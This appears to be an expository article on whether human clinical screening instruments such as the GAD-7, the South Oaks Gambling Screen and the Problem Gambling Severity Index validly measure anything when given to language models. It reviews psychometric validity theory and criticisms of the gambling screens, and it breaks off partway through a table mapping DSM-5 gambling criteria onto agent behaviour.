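# Validity of human clinical screening instruments when applied to AI agents

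## What a clinical screen measures and what must hold for its score to apply to a model

A clinical screening instrument, or screen, is a short set of questions that flags people who may have a disorder. Doctors and survey researchers use screens because a psychiatric interview takes time and a trained interviewer, while a patient can answer seven or nine questions in a waiting room. Researchers have recently given these questionnaires to large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have scored the models' betting in simulated gambling against clinical signs of pathological gambling. They report the results on the human scale, often with the human labels. Whether those scores measure anything in a model is a question of validity, which psychologists have disputed since the 1950s.

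In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) cast several chatbots as psychotherapy clients. A researcher acting as therapist asked open questions about early experiences, relationships and work, then gave the models a battery of clinical questionnaires while they stayed in the client's role. One was the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. ChatGPT, in its extended-thinking mode, scored 12 when given one item per turn and 0 when given all seven in a single prompt. In a person, 12 counts as moderate anxiety. Khadangi and colleagues use the human thresholds to locate a model's output on a human scale, and they deny that the thresholds establish a diagnosis, a trait or a symptom. That leaves open what the score of 12 is evidence of, if anything.

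### What a 12 means in a person

*A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) started from 13 candidate questions, most of them drawn from the American psychiatric manual's diagnostic criteria for the disorder. Patients rated how often each symptom had bothered them over the previous two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), and the seven questions that correlated most strongly with the total score became the GAD-7. Two mental health professionals, who did not know the questionnaire scores, then interviewed 965 of the patients by telephone within a week of their clinic visit and diagnosed generalized anxiety disorder in 73 of them.

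Those interviews served as the criterion against which the team checked the scores. At a cut-off of 10, the questionnaire identified 89% of the 73 patients with the disorder and correctly screened out 82% of the 892 without it. That is about 65 true cases and about 160 false positives, so only 29% of the people who screened positive had the disorder. Spitzer and colleagues therefore describe a positive result as a probable diagnosis that further evaluation should confirm. The interviewers also applied a stricter standard than the questionnaire, requiring symptoms that had lasted at least six months.

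The same total also serves as a measure of severity. Scores of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of the mild, moderate and severe ranges. These labels have some meaning because patients in the higher ranges fared worse. Patients in the lowest range reported that symptoms had interfered with their usual activities on an average of 3.9 days in the past three months, compared with 16.8 days for those in the severe range.

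A person's score of 12 supports two modest conclusions: the person should have a proper assessment, and probably functions less well than people with low scores. Both conclusions rest on the team's findings from about 2,700 patients, and the wording of the seven questions alone would not support them. ChatGPT's 12 is calculated the same way, but there is no clinician's diagnosis to compare it with, and no one has shown that models with higher scores function worse in the way those patients did.

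### Constructs, reliability and validity

In psychology, a construct is the property that a score is meant to reflect, such as anxiety or gambling disorder. Cronbach and Meehl made the idea standard in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), where they defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They had only human test-takers in mind. An indicator is one scored item or behaviour that counts toward the total, such as a patient's rating of how often they have trouble relaxing.

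Reliability is the repeatability of a score. When patients filled in the candidate questions a second time within a week, the agreement between their two GAD-7 scores was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. Internal consistency is a different matter: it is how strongly the items of a scale vary together, and researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation *r* between them,

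alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The GAD-7's alpha was 0.92, which for seven items implies an average correlation of about 0.62 between items. Alpha alone is weak evidence that items belong together, because it also rises with the number of items. Twenty items with an average correlation of only 0.2 have an alpha of 0.83, which many test manuals would present as a good result.

Items can also vary together for reasons unrelated to the construct. Cronbach and Meehl cite a test of data interpretation whose scores depended partly on reasoning and partly on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item. They warn that high internal consistency may even lower validity, and that it counts in favour of a test only where the theory of the trait predicts that the items should correlate. This warning also applies to language models. If a model picked high options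 for every question in half of its runs and low options in the other half, alpha would be close to 1 whatever the questionnaire was about.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl thought psychologists needed it whenever no single criterion defines what they want to measure. In their worked example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or, equally, academic ambition. Further results can help separate these interpretations. The test also correlates with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The case for interpreting the score as anxiety depends on how well these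 results fit the theory of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws connecting constructs with each other and with observations a nomological network, and held that a construct must be part of one to have scientific standing.

The GAD-7 has a network of this sort, though not a tidy one. Spitzer and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.72 and 0.74 with two other anxiety scales, and at 0.75 with a depression scale. A measure of general distress could produce the same correlations. The argument that the GAD-7 measures anxiety in particular relies on a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items that vary together, in which the anxiety and depression items formed separate groups.

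Later theorists took the concept in two directions. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, treated validity as a matter of degree that new findings can raise or lower, and included in it the usefulness of scores and the consequences of acting on them. The professional standards for testing in the United States, quoted by Bandalos (2018) in *Validity*, similarly define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. A questionnaire might therefore be valid for screening patients but not for ranking chatbots. Bandalos adds that no definition currently satisfies everyone.

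Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This definition leaves out correlations with other variables, and validation becomes the study of how the attribute produces the answers. Critics objected more to the simplicity than to the causal requirement. Shepard (2016) agreed that testers need a theory of how respondents arrive at their answers, but saw no reason to think that a simpler concept would lead to wiser science.

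The two approaches require different evidence about a language model, and a score of 12 alone provides neither. Cronbach and Meehl's approach requires a network of findings about models. The findings about humans can't substitute for it, since sweating palms and days of disability have no obvious counterpart in a chatbot. Borsboom's approach requires a state of the model whose variation causes its answers to vary. An investigator might in principle find one, and a model is in some respects easier to experiment on than a person. But if the model gave its answers because it recognised a famous questionnaire, or because it was playing an anxious client well, that state would not be their cause.

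Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) take a more modest approach in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field. They use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state underlies it. This avoids much of the metaphysics but still requires evidence, because a pattern that appears when items are presented one per turn and disappears when they are presented together is not very systematic. It also weakens the case for the clinical label, since "moderate anxiety" is a strange name for a response pattern unless the pattern is associated with something else that anxiety is associated with.

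### One cause, or a sum by definition

Adding seven answers into one number needs a justification, and there are two standard ones. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden illustrate them with dominance and socioeconomic status in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*.

Dominant people tend to agree that they would make good military leaders, that they try to control others, and that they would like a job with power over others. Their dominance causes these answers. A model in which one property causes all the indicators is called reflective. In its usual form, each item's score equals a constant, plus the property multiplied by a loading (how strongly that item responds to the property), plus error. The model can be tested because, among people with the same level of dominance, the answers should no longer correlate, since dominance is the only cause they share.

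Socioeconomic status works the other way round. A researcher combines income, education and neighbourhood into an index, so a pay rise raises a person's status rather than resulting from it. In a formative index like this, the indicators define the total and need not correlate at all.

Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, argue that the word "formative" has been used for two different things, causes of a property and parts of a composite. Losing a job, divorcing and moving house may each cause exposure to stress, which exists apart from that list and has other causes. A composite is an exact weighted sum. The analyst chooses the weights and may combine the parts purely for convenience, even if they share no concept. To tell the types apart, Bollen and Bauldry suggest imagining that the property changes and asking whether every indicator should change with it, then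 imagining that one indicator changes and asking whether the property should change. They also ask what happens when an item is left out. Any one of several good dominance items can be dropped, but removing income from an index of socioeconomic status produces a different index.

The evidence a researcher needs depends on which defence they choose. For a reflective scale, a high alpha is supporting evidence and a low one is a real problem. Alpha is nearly irrelevant to a composite, whose author should instead justify the weights and show that the total predicts what matters better than its parts do. Clinical criteria don't fit neatly into either category, and Borsboom and colleagues leave open which model fits the relation between mental disorders and the symptoms psychiatrists use to diagnose them. In *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*, Brauer, Day and Graham add the possibility of a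 "measurement fiction", a label for things that correlate but have no unified cause. They think even socioeconomic status might turn out to be one.

The evidence for a reflective model normally comes from differences between people, and Borsboom and colleagues stress that such evidence shows very little about the processes inside any single person. A researcher studying one chatbot has no population of people to compare, so they must choose whether to compare repeated runs of the same AI model, different prompts, or different AI models. Each choice yields its own alpha and factor analysis, and there is no reason to expect the results to agree.

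### Three uses of clinical instruments on AI

The most direct way to apply a screen is to give the model the questionnaire and score its answers, as in the ChatGPT case. The data are then self-reports, or at least text in the form of self-reports.

Researchers can also score a model's behaviour instead of its answers to questions. Loss chasing, which means continuing to gamble or betting more to win back losses, is a recognised sign of gambling problems in people. In a simulated casino, researchers can count how often a model raises its stake after a loss. This avoids the concern that the model is only repeating how people describe themselves, but researchers must then decide which action in the game corresponds to the clinical sign.

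A composite index merges several behavioural scores into one number. The main example is the Irrationality Index, a weighted score of betting behaviour that researchers devised in 2025 for language models playing a slot machine. Its weights and choice of components are additional assumptions that do not come from any clinical instrument.

### The six premises

Six premises must hold for a model's score on a human clinical screen to support a claim such as "this model is moderately anxious" or "this model gambles pathologically".

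1. **The screen measures the disorder in people.** If it does this poorly, a model's score inherits the fault.
2. **Its criteria keep their meaning when someone rewrites them for an agent.** One GAD-7 item is "Being so restless that it is hard to sit still", which presupposes a body. Khadangi and colleagues adapted wordings in their battery that assumed embodiment, family life or calendar time, so that "over the past week" became "over your recent interactions with users". Whether the new question is about the same thing is a matter for evidence.
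3. **The parts of the score reflect one property.** Without this, two models can reach the same total by unrelated routes.
4. **The score reflects the model and not the prompt or answer format.** Cronbach and Meehl observed that when a passing influence swings scores over a wide range, there are limits to how far a result can represent someone's typical behaviour. A swing from 12 to 0 is a wide range on a 21-point scale.
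5. **Equal scores mean the same in people and models.** Psychometricians call the general condition measurement invariance, and test for it before comparing two groups of people.
6. **Cut-offs and predictions carry over.** The GAD-7 threshold of 10 suited a particular mix of American primary care patients. Even a perfectly comparable score would not show that 10 is the right place to draw a line for chatbots, or that anything follows once a model crosses it.

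Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that the usual practice fails at several of these points together. They separate a population mismatch (the model does not come from the group on which researchers calibrated the test) from a construct mismatch (the trait may not exist in models in its human form). They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse, so a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died. Similarly, if ChatGPT's score of 12 is not evidence of anxiety, a developer could not cite a score of 0 as evidence of calm.

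Not every claim needs all six premises. A researcher who reports only that a model raises its bets after losses under a stated prompt is describing behaviour and need not refer to human disorders. An index presented as formative does not need premise 3, provided its author defends the weights. Premises 5 and 6 apply when a researcher uses a human category or threshold, as published studies often do. Any one premise can fail while the others hold, so the sections below examine each in turn, beginning with how well two widely used gambling screens measure gambling disorder in people.

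## How the South Oaks Gambling Screen and the Problem Gambling Severity Index were built and criticised

Two questionnaires have dominated surveys of gambling problems. Henry Lesieur, a sociologist, and Sheila Blume, a psychiatrist, published the South Oaks Gambling Screen (SOGS) in 1987 to find pathological gamblers among hospital patients. In 2001 the Canadian researchers Ferris and Wynne published the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), designed to count problem gamblers in the general population. Gambling researchers have criticised both ever since. Much of the criticism is about whether the questions together measure gambling disorder, harm from gambling, or a mixture that nobody has quite defined, and Premise 1 depends on the answer.

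### What the SOGS counts

*Revising the South Oaks Gambling Screen in Different Settings* (Lesieur and Blume, 1993) describes the screen's development sample of 1,616 people. It included 867 patients admitted to South Oaks Hospital in New York State for substance use disorders or pathological gambling. The others were 213 members of Gamblers Anonymous, 384 university students and 152 hospital employees. Lesieur and Blume compared the patients' scores with the judgements of counsellors and family members, and chose 5 as the cut-off that best limited both false positives and false negatives.

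The screen has 20 scored items, each worth one point. Eleven of them cover a broad range of conduct, feelings and trouble:

- going back another day to win back lost money
- claiming to have won after losing
- feeling that one has had a gambling problem
- gambling more than intended
- being criticised for gambling
- feeling guilty about it
- wanting to stop but doubting that one could
- hiding betting slips or money from family
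- having arguments about money that centred on gambling
- failing to repay a loan because of gambling
- losing time from work or school

The other nine points come from a checklist of where the respondent got money to gamble or to pay gambling debts. The scored sources are household money, a spouse, other relatives, banks, credit cards, loan sharks, the sale of securities, the sale of property, and bad cheques. Credit lines with a bookmaker or a casino are also listed but earn no points. A total of 0 means "no problem", 1 to 4 "some problem", and 5 or more "probable pathological gambler".

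Most questions in the South Oaks Gambling Screen ask whether something has *ever* happened, so a woman who gambled away her savings at 25 and has not placed a bet since will keep her score for life. The item about having had a gambling problem gives the same point for "yes, in the past but not now" as for "yes".

A score of exactly 5 on the 20-item South Oaks Gambling Screen can come from 15,504 different sets of five items. One person might have got money to gamble from five different sources. Another might have chased losses, lied about winning, gambled more than intended, felt guilty and heard complaints about it. Both would be classed as probable pathological gamblers, although none of their points come from the same items. This is harmless if all 20 items are interchangeable signs of one condition, but critics doubted that they are.

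### The case against the borrowing items

Granero, Jiménez-Murcia and colleagues (2020) review the main criticisms of the South Oaks Gambling Screen in *Presence of problematic and disordered gambling in older age*, a validation study with Spaniards aged 50 and over. Critics often complain that ten of the 20 items are about borrowing or otherwise raising money. They also point out that the screen leaves out tolerance and withdrawal. Tolerance means needing larger bets to get the same excitement, and withdrawal means becoming restless or irritable when trying to stop.

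The omission has a historical explanation. Pathological gambling entered the American *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) with its third edition in 1980. The revised third edition of 1987 modelled the criteria on those for substance dependence, and so treated gambling as an addiction. Lesieur and Blume drew on both versions for the South Oaks Gambling Screen (SOGS). None of its 20 scored questions is about tolerance or withdrawal, although Svetieva and Walker (2008) write in *Inconsistency between concept and measurement* that the SOGS covers both.

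Lesieur answered his critics in 2006. Gambino and Lesieur, in *The South Oaks Gambling Screen (SOGS)*, reanalysed earlier data on 327 gamblers in treatment and 845 gamblers from the general population. For each item they calculated a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of treated gamblers who say yes / share of general-population gamblers who say yes.

An answer with a ratio of 1 gives no information about which group someone belongs to, and medical researchers usually regard anything above 10 as large. Every SOGS item had a ratio above 10. Failing to repay a loan had a ratio of 520, since 52% of the treated gamblers had failed to repay one, against 0.1% of the others. Seven of the ten most discriminating items were about raising money. Gambino and Lesieur thought this unsurprising, because people who chase their losses need money to keep gambling. They added that the original screen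 gave points only for forms of borrowing that separated pathological gamblers from others.

This is good evidence that the borrowing items are relevant, though the largest ratios are fragile. The ratios of 520 for unpaid loans, 400 for bank loans and 350 for selling property each depend on about one of the 845 respondents from the general population (0.12%), and a second such respondent would have halved the ratio. Gambino and Lesieur also compared two extremes, assuming that the treated gamblers had the disorder and the others did not. This leaves out the people in the middle, whom a screen has most trouble classifying.

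The ratios also can't show that the items should count for ten separate points. Each ratio was calculated for one item alone, and an item can discriminate very well while adding no information to another item. The nine sources of money belong to a single question, which applies only to people who have borrowed to gamble or to pay gambling debts. Someone who has never done so answers no nine times, while someone who has may score several points for one episode of debt. On a reflective scale, answers to different items should not correlate among gamblers of equal severity. Answers to the money checklist probably would, because they also depend on whether a person needed to borrow and who would lend to them.

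Where gamblers get money also differs from place to place. *Resting-state EEG power and machine-learning classification in adult males with gambling disorder* reports that the Turkish version dropped three items that did not separate pathological gamblers from controls and added two that suited local habits, such as borrowing from friends and turning gold or jewellery into cash. The changes may have improved the Turkish screen, but they also suggest that some of the original points reflect how Americans got money in the 1980s.

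### A screen without a definition

Granero and colleagues report a more basic objection, that no clear definition of disordered gambling guided the choice of items. The items came from the psychiatric criteria, the research literature and professional judgement. As a result, questions about the consequences of gambling far outnumber questions about gambling itself. The items on going back to win back lost money and on gambling more than intended describe gambling itself, but most of the others are about debts, quarrels, concealment and regret.

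The lack of a definition of disordered gambling makes some disputes hard to settle. Lesieur and Blume mention an early finding that some people who scored 5 or more gambled less than once a week, while some regular gamblers scored only 3 or 4. They recommend checking such "incongruent" cases for error, or for respondents who played down their gambling. But the cases are incongruent only if disordered gambling has to be frequent. A man who loses the rent at the casino once a month could truthfully report both infrequent gambling and serious trouble, and whether he has the disorder depends on how it is defined.

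Gambino and Lesieur replied that nobody else had a better standard. Panels of experts choose the criteria in each edition of the DSM, usually without rigorous validation studies, so a mismatch between the SOGS and the newest edition doesn't prove the SOGS wrong. This is a fair reply, but it also weakens the case for the SOGS, because without an agreed standard, agreement with the DSM doesn't prove that the SOGS measures the right thing either.

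Lesieur and Blume's defence of the lifetime questions is stronger. They had designed the screen largely for patients in treatment for alcohol and drug problems, and a gambling problem in remission matters to a clinician worried about relapse, but much less to a government that wants to know how many people currently need help. They accepted this and suggested that surveys ask about the past six or twelve months as well as a person's lifetime, which many surveys did by 2006.

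### Do people misread the questions?

Another explanation for the SOGS's many false positives, which Ladouceur and colleagues put forward in 2000, is that respondents misunderstand the items. In their studies of schoolchildren, adolescents and adults, some participants did so, and fewer scored as problem gamblers or probable pathological gamblers after the researchers clarified the items.

A drop like this is hard to interpret without a comparison group that answers twice with no explanation, because people who score high the first time tend to score lower the second. In *Explaining the High False Positive Rate of the South Oaks Gambling Screen*, Thompson, Walker and colleagues (2005) criticised the earlier methods and had gamblers in and out of treatment complete the screen with and without clarification. Clarification had no significant overall effect on scores, and they concluded that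 misunderstanding did not cause the false positives. Some people's scores could still have risen while others' fell, leaving the average unchanged. But if most gamblers do understand the questions, the critics' case against the content is stronger, because better wording alone would not stop the screen from flagging the wrong people.

Wording does matter for individual items, and chasing is the best example. In *The Chase*, his 1984 book on compulsive gamblers, Lesieur distinguished short-term chasing, which is common among regular gamblers, from long-term chasing, which is not. Respondents therefore score on the SOGS item only if they go back *another day* most times or every time they lose. Research for the original screen found that chasing less than half the time did not separate pathological gamblers from others. In the reanalysis, 80% of the treated gamblers and 1.4% of the general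 sample scored on this item, a ratio of 57. For the chasing criterion in the fourth edition of the DSM (DSM-IV), Gambino and Lesieur calculated a ratio of only 12, because 7.3% of non-pathological gamblers also met it.

### Nine questions for a population survey

The PGSI is part of a longer questionnaire, the Canadian Problem Gambling Index, which also asks about gambling behaviour, factors associated with gambling problems, and demographic details. Walker, Blaszczynski and colleagues (2010) describe its construction in *Clinical Assessment of Problem Gamblers Identified Using the Canadian Problem Gambling Index*, a report for the South Australian gambling regulator. Ferris and Wynne began with a literature review and a pilot study of 143 people, then gave the questionnaire to 3,120 Canadians from the general population. When 417 respondents retook it, the correlation between their two scores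 was 0.78.

Unlike the SOGS, the index was based on a definition. A Canadian task force had defined problem gambling as gambling behaviour with negative consequences for the gambler, people close to the gambler, or the community. Ferris and Wynne asked twelve experts to judge the index's nine items against this concept. The experts agreed that five items were about gambling behaviour and four about its consequences, and that together they covered problem gambling extremely well.

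PGSI respondents report how often each thing has happened in the past 12 months, from 0 ("never") through 1 ("sometimes") and 2 ("most of the time") to 3 ("almost always"). The total runs from 0 to 27. A score of 1 or 2 indicates low-risk gambling, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling. The last column of this table lists the scored SOGS item closest to each PGSI item.

| PGSI item | Developers' grouping | Closest SOGS item |
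|---|---|---|
| Betting more than one could afford to lose | Behaviour | Gambling more than intended |
| Needing larger sums for the same excitement | Behaviour | None |
| Going back another day to win back losses | Behaviour | The same, but only after most or all losses |
| Borrowing or selling something to get money to gamble | Behaviour | The nine sources of money |
| Feeling that one might have a gambling problem | Behaviour | Feeling that one has had a problem |
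| Health problems from gambling, including stress and anxiety | Consequence | None |
| Being criticised for betting, or told one has a problem | Consequence | The same |
| Financial problems for oneself or the household | Consequence | None |
| Feeling guilty about gambling or its results | Consequence | The same |

The PGSI corrects several faults of the SOGS. It includes a question on tolerance, covers the past year, and has one question on borrowing out of nine. Gambino and Lesieur thought that merging the borrowing questions had a drawback, because a single broad question would also count people whose borrowing was harmless. A similar objection applies to the scoring of the chasing item. Someone who "sometimes" goes back to win back losses earns a point on the PGSI, although research for the SOGS had found that occasional chasing did not distinguish problem gamblers from others, and Lesieur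 and Blume gave it no point.

The items on guilt and criticism were also among the weakest in the SOGS. Gambino and Lesieur ranked the 20 items by likelihood ratio, and criticism came 17th, guilt 18th and gambling more than intended 19th. This choice of items is still easy to defend for a survey. None of the 845 general-population gamblers had borrowed from a loan shark, so that item would barely distinguish between ordinary gamblers, however well it works in a hospital. Guilt and overspending are common enough to help distinguish between gamblers with less extreme problems.

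### Harm in the definition, addiction in the items

Elena Svetieva and Michael Walker, who worked at a gambling treatment clinic in Sydney, made the most detailed objection to the PGSI's content. They distinguish the concept of problem gambling as a milder degree of an addiction from the public health concept of it as gambling that causes harm, whatever the mechanism. The Canadian definition fits the harm concept, but eight of the nine PGSI items come from the SOGS and the DSM-IV, which were designed to identify pathological gamblers.

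The two concepts can classify the same person differently. Svetieva and Walker describe someone who is preoccupied with gambling, needs ever longer sessions and has withdrawal symptoms, but bets such small amounts that no problems follow. Under the harm definition, this person isn't a problem gambler. Neither is a wealthy person with plenty of free time who loses large sums without missing them. On this view, chasing losses matters only because it may lead someone to lose more than they can afford.

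Svetieva and Walker find the four consequence items inadequate as well. Two cover harm to health and finances, but no item specifically covers damage to relationships, work or legal standing. "Health problems" might mean physical illness to one respondent and depression or heavy smoking to another. The other two items, on criticism and guilt, may measure moral attitudes more than damage. A person with a disapproving spouse may hear criticism after every lottery ticket, and someone from a strict background may feel guilty after any bet. They note that Lesieur himself had named these two as the SOGS items least helpful for identifying problem gambling.

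Part of this argument depends on what kind of measure the PGSI is. If it is a formative index of harm, omitting legal trouble or lost jobs changes what it measures. If it is a reflective scale, it doesn't need to list every harm, and chasing losses could be excellent evidence of harmful gambling without being a harm itself. Svetieva and Walker show that chasing is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm, but it could still be a good sign of harm.

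Ferris and Wynne would probably favour the reflective reading, since they presented high internal consistency as a merit and said they wanted to cover both behaviour and consequences. But a reflective scale needs an account of the condition that produces the answers, and the task force's definition doesn't provide one because it defines problem gambling by its consequences. The addiction model would supply a cause, but Ferris and Wynne had rejected a medical model of gambling in favour of a social one.

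Researchers disagree about which items measure behaviour. The twelve experts counted five. Auer, Ricijas and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Online Problem Gaming Behavior Index*, count only two, needing larger sums and returning to win back losses. Feeling that one might have a problem, for example, is hard to class as gambling behaviour. Counts of the consequence items also vary. Half the items describe negative impacts according to *Opportunity Costs or Not?*, a validation study of a gambling harm scale, but an Australian content analysis cited by Svetieva and Walker found only one item on personal and social consequences.

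Auer and colleagues also tested how far behaviour alone accounts for PGSI scores. They gave 10,000 customers of the Croatian lottery's website the PGSI and 12 new questions, most of them about conduct such as topping up an account during a session, betting winnings again straight away, or gambling for more than four hours a day. The two totals correlated at 0.68, and three factors from the new questions together explained 52% of the variation in PGSI scores. Auer and colleagues see this as support for spotting problem gambling from players' betting records. The result is encouraging, but participants reported both their conduct and their problems in the same survey. Anyone who tends to admit or deny things would do so in both, which could have raised the correlation. Even so, the new questions left about half of the variation in PGSI scores unexplained.

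### Validating one screen with another

Svetieva and Walker's other main complaint is that the validation of gambling screens is circular. The PGSI correlated at 0.83 with both the SOGS and a DSM-IV questionnaire, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because the PGSI drew items from both. A question about guilt in one questionnaire will correlate with nearly the same question in another. The SOGS was likewise derived from the DSM criteria and tested against them, and it then influenced the DSM-IV. Svetieva and Walker quote an earlier review that called the result "psychometric tautology".

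Gambino and Lesieur regard much the same pattern of correlations as impressive evidence of convergent validity, meaning agreement between different measures of the same thing. They are right that the questionnaires might not have agreed, and a correlation of only 0.3 between two lists of similar questions would have meant something was badly wrong. But the agreement is weak evidence about what the questionnaires measure, because any fault in the questions they share, such as a dependence on moral attitudes, would affect both.

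The same problem affects comparisons with other variables. In an Australian study of three screens, the PGSI was the most closely related to people's own ratings of their gambling problem, wanting help, family history, stress and depression. Cronbach and Meehl thought a construct needs this sort of network of findings. However, one PGSI item is a rating of whether the respondent has a problem, and another mentions stress and anxiety. Wanting help and family history are better tests because no PGSI item covers either.

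### One dimension or several

Adding the items together makes most sense if they vary along one dimension, and there is fairly good evidence that the PGSI's items do. Auer and colleagues cite an analysis of 25,000 Canadians that supported a single dimension, and Walker and colleagues list several smaller studies with the same result. They also report a Cronbach's alpha ranging from 0.84 in the original Canadian survey to 0.97 among 262 New Zealanders.

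Those alphas differ more than they appear to. With nine items, an alpha of 0.84 implies an average correlation of about 0.37 between items, while 0.97 implies about 0.78. The questions are the same, so the difference must come largely from the people or the setting. In the Croatian survey, 53% of respondents scored 0, meaning they answered "never" to all nine items. When a sample combines many such people with a few who have every kind of trouble, all the items will correlate, even if they would form distinct clusters among people with at least some trouble.

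Researchers have also applied a stricter test, the Rasch model. In its simplest form, for yes-or-no items, the probability that a person says yes depends only on the gap between the person's severity *θ* and the item's severity *b*:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

Borrowing from a loan shark would have a high *b* and feeling guilty a low one. If the model holds, the total contains all the information that the answers provide about a person's severity, so the 15,504 ways of scoring 5 on the SOGS would be equivalent as measures of severity. If the model fails, two people with the same total may differ in severity or in something else.

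For the PGSI, Walker and colleagues cite a Rasch analysis in which every item contributed to the overall score. Auer and colleagues report a less favourable study, which found that total scores can rank people by severity but can't be treated as evenly spaced. If so, a person who scores 12 has more severe problems than a person who scores 6, but not necessarily twice as severe, and the step from 2 to 4 may not reflect the same increase in severity as the step from 12 to 14. The same study found little support for the middle categories. Auer and colleagues suggest that too many items describe serious problems for the scale to distinguish between people with milder ones.

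The SOGS has a less consistent record. Its developers treated it as one scale. A Finnish study of 4,484 people instead favoured a bifactor model, in which every item reflects both a general severity factor and one of two narrower factors. One narrower factor covers effects mainly on the gambler, and the other covers effects on other people as well. Granero and colleagues confirmed this structure in their older Spanish sample, but only 47 of their 408 participants were patients. They also combined some rarely endorsed items to make the model fit, so the structure they tested isn't exactly that of the 20-point score. *Gambling problems among Lebanese adults* reports three factors: loss of control, sources of money, and the financial, psychological and social consequences.

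The bifactor result partly supports both sides. The strong general factor justifies using the total as a rough measure of severity, but the narrower factors show that the total loses some information. The factor for sources of money in the Lebanese data may have little to do with the psychology of gambling, since its items come from one checklist.

### The same score by different routes

Even if problem gambling could be measured perfectly on a single dimension, that would not explain how people develop it. Alex Blaszczynski, who later led the South Australian study with Walker, described three routes into problem gambling in the 2002 pathways model he developed with Lia Nower. All three start with easy access to gambling and with conditioning, in which unpredictable wins train people to keep betting.

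Some gamblers had no psychiatric problem beforehand and drift into heavy gambling through habit, poor judgement and mistaken beliefs about their chances. If they become anxious or depressed, it is largely because of their losses. Emotionally vulnerable gamblers were already anxious or depressed, often had trouble coping with stress, and gamble to escape or to change their mood. Antisocial impulsivist gamblers may share these vulnerabilities but are also highly impulsive in many areas of life, and often have a history of substance misuse or antisocial behaviour.

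People on all three routes may end up chasing losses, borrowing money and feeling guilty, and may score 12 on the PGSI with identical answers. This problem is separate from that of people reaching the same total through different items. A factor analysis of the answers may not detect it, because the analysis shows which problems occur together, and the same debts and quarrels can occur together whatever caused them. The PGSI's health item illustrates this limitation because it treats stress and anxiety as results of gambling. An emotionally vulnerable gambler who was anxious first, and gambled because of it, has to decide how much of the anxiety to blame on the gambling.

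A screen can be useful whether or not the pathways model is right. A survey can estimate how many people have gambling problems without establishing how those problems developed. The causes matter when someone wants to explain a score or act on it. A gambler who mainly misunderstands odds may need only brief counselling, which would do little for someone who gambles to escape a long-standing depression.

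Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden require a valid test's scores to be caused by the attribute it measures, and the pathways model also makes it less clear what that attribute could be. All three pathways might lead to the same loss of control, which the screens could then measure. Or "gambling disorder" might be close to what Brauer, Day and Graham call a measurement fiction. The factor studies fit both possibilities.

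### What a score can support in people

Walker and Svetieva, two of the PGSI's sharpest critics, both worked on the South Australian study. It appeared after Walker's death, two years after their critique. The researchers interviewed 147 gamblers at length, because people who answer a checklist may not understand the criteria as clinicians do. They concluded that the PGSI in its present form is useful for its main purpose, measuring problem gambling, but of limited use in treatment.

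That conclusion is reasonable given what Ferris and Wynne set out to do. A survey compares the total scores of thousands of people who answer the same questions about their past year, so many of the ambiguities in single answers will matter less in the aggregate. Errors that affect a whole group, such as a stronger habit of feeling guilty, will not average out. A therapist whose patient scores 9 has to find out which answers produced that score, and why the patient gave them, before deciding what to do.

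The strength of the evidence also varies across the range of scores. Currie, Hodgins and Casey (2012), in *Validity of the Problem Gambling Severity Index Interpretive Categories*, point out that only the "problem gambler" category underwent any validity testing during development, although more than 95% of gamblers fall into one of the other three. Premise 1 is therefore best supported for high scores, which identify people with serious gambling-related trouble more often than chance, though with many false positives. Support is weaker for the middle categories, and weaker still for the claim that a total score reveals an addiction, a loss of control or any other particular condition.

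## Rewriting clinical criteria as things an agent can do

No published study appears to have given a language model the PGSI or the SOGS and scored its answers. *Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?* turned each of the nine PGSI items into a prompt about gambling, sent the prompts to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and asked 23 treatment professionals to judge the replies as advice.

In the main study of models as gamblers, *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had language models play a simulated slot machine. They used neither screen, and took their clinical framework from the American psychiatric manual (DSM-5) and from research on gamblers' mistaken beliefs. In the 2026 version they also searched the models' reasoning for thirty expressions based on questionnaires about such beliefs, and they acknowledge that the expressions are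 their own and not a published instrument. The faults of the SOGS's money checklist therefore don't affect their results, but they still had to decide which action in a game corresponds to a clinical sign, which is the problem in Premise 2.

### The criteria one at a time

DSM-5, published in 2013, lists nine criteria for gambling disorder. A person must meet at least four of them within 12 months, and the gambling must lead to clinically significant impairment or distress. Three criteria closely resemble PGSI items: needing larger bets for the same excitement, returning another day to win back losses, and getting money from others.

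Suppose a researcher tells a model that it has $100 in a casino and can either bet or stop in each round. The table sorts the criteria by what the researcher could observe in this setting. A criterion marked "Direct" would be visible in the model's bets or text. One marked "Needs means" could appear only if the setting supplied something more, such as a lender. One marked "None" has no clear counterpart.

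| Sign in a person | Instrument | What might count in an agent | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going back another day to win back losses | Both | Raising the stake after a loss, if "another day" is dropped | Direct |
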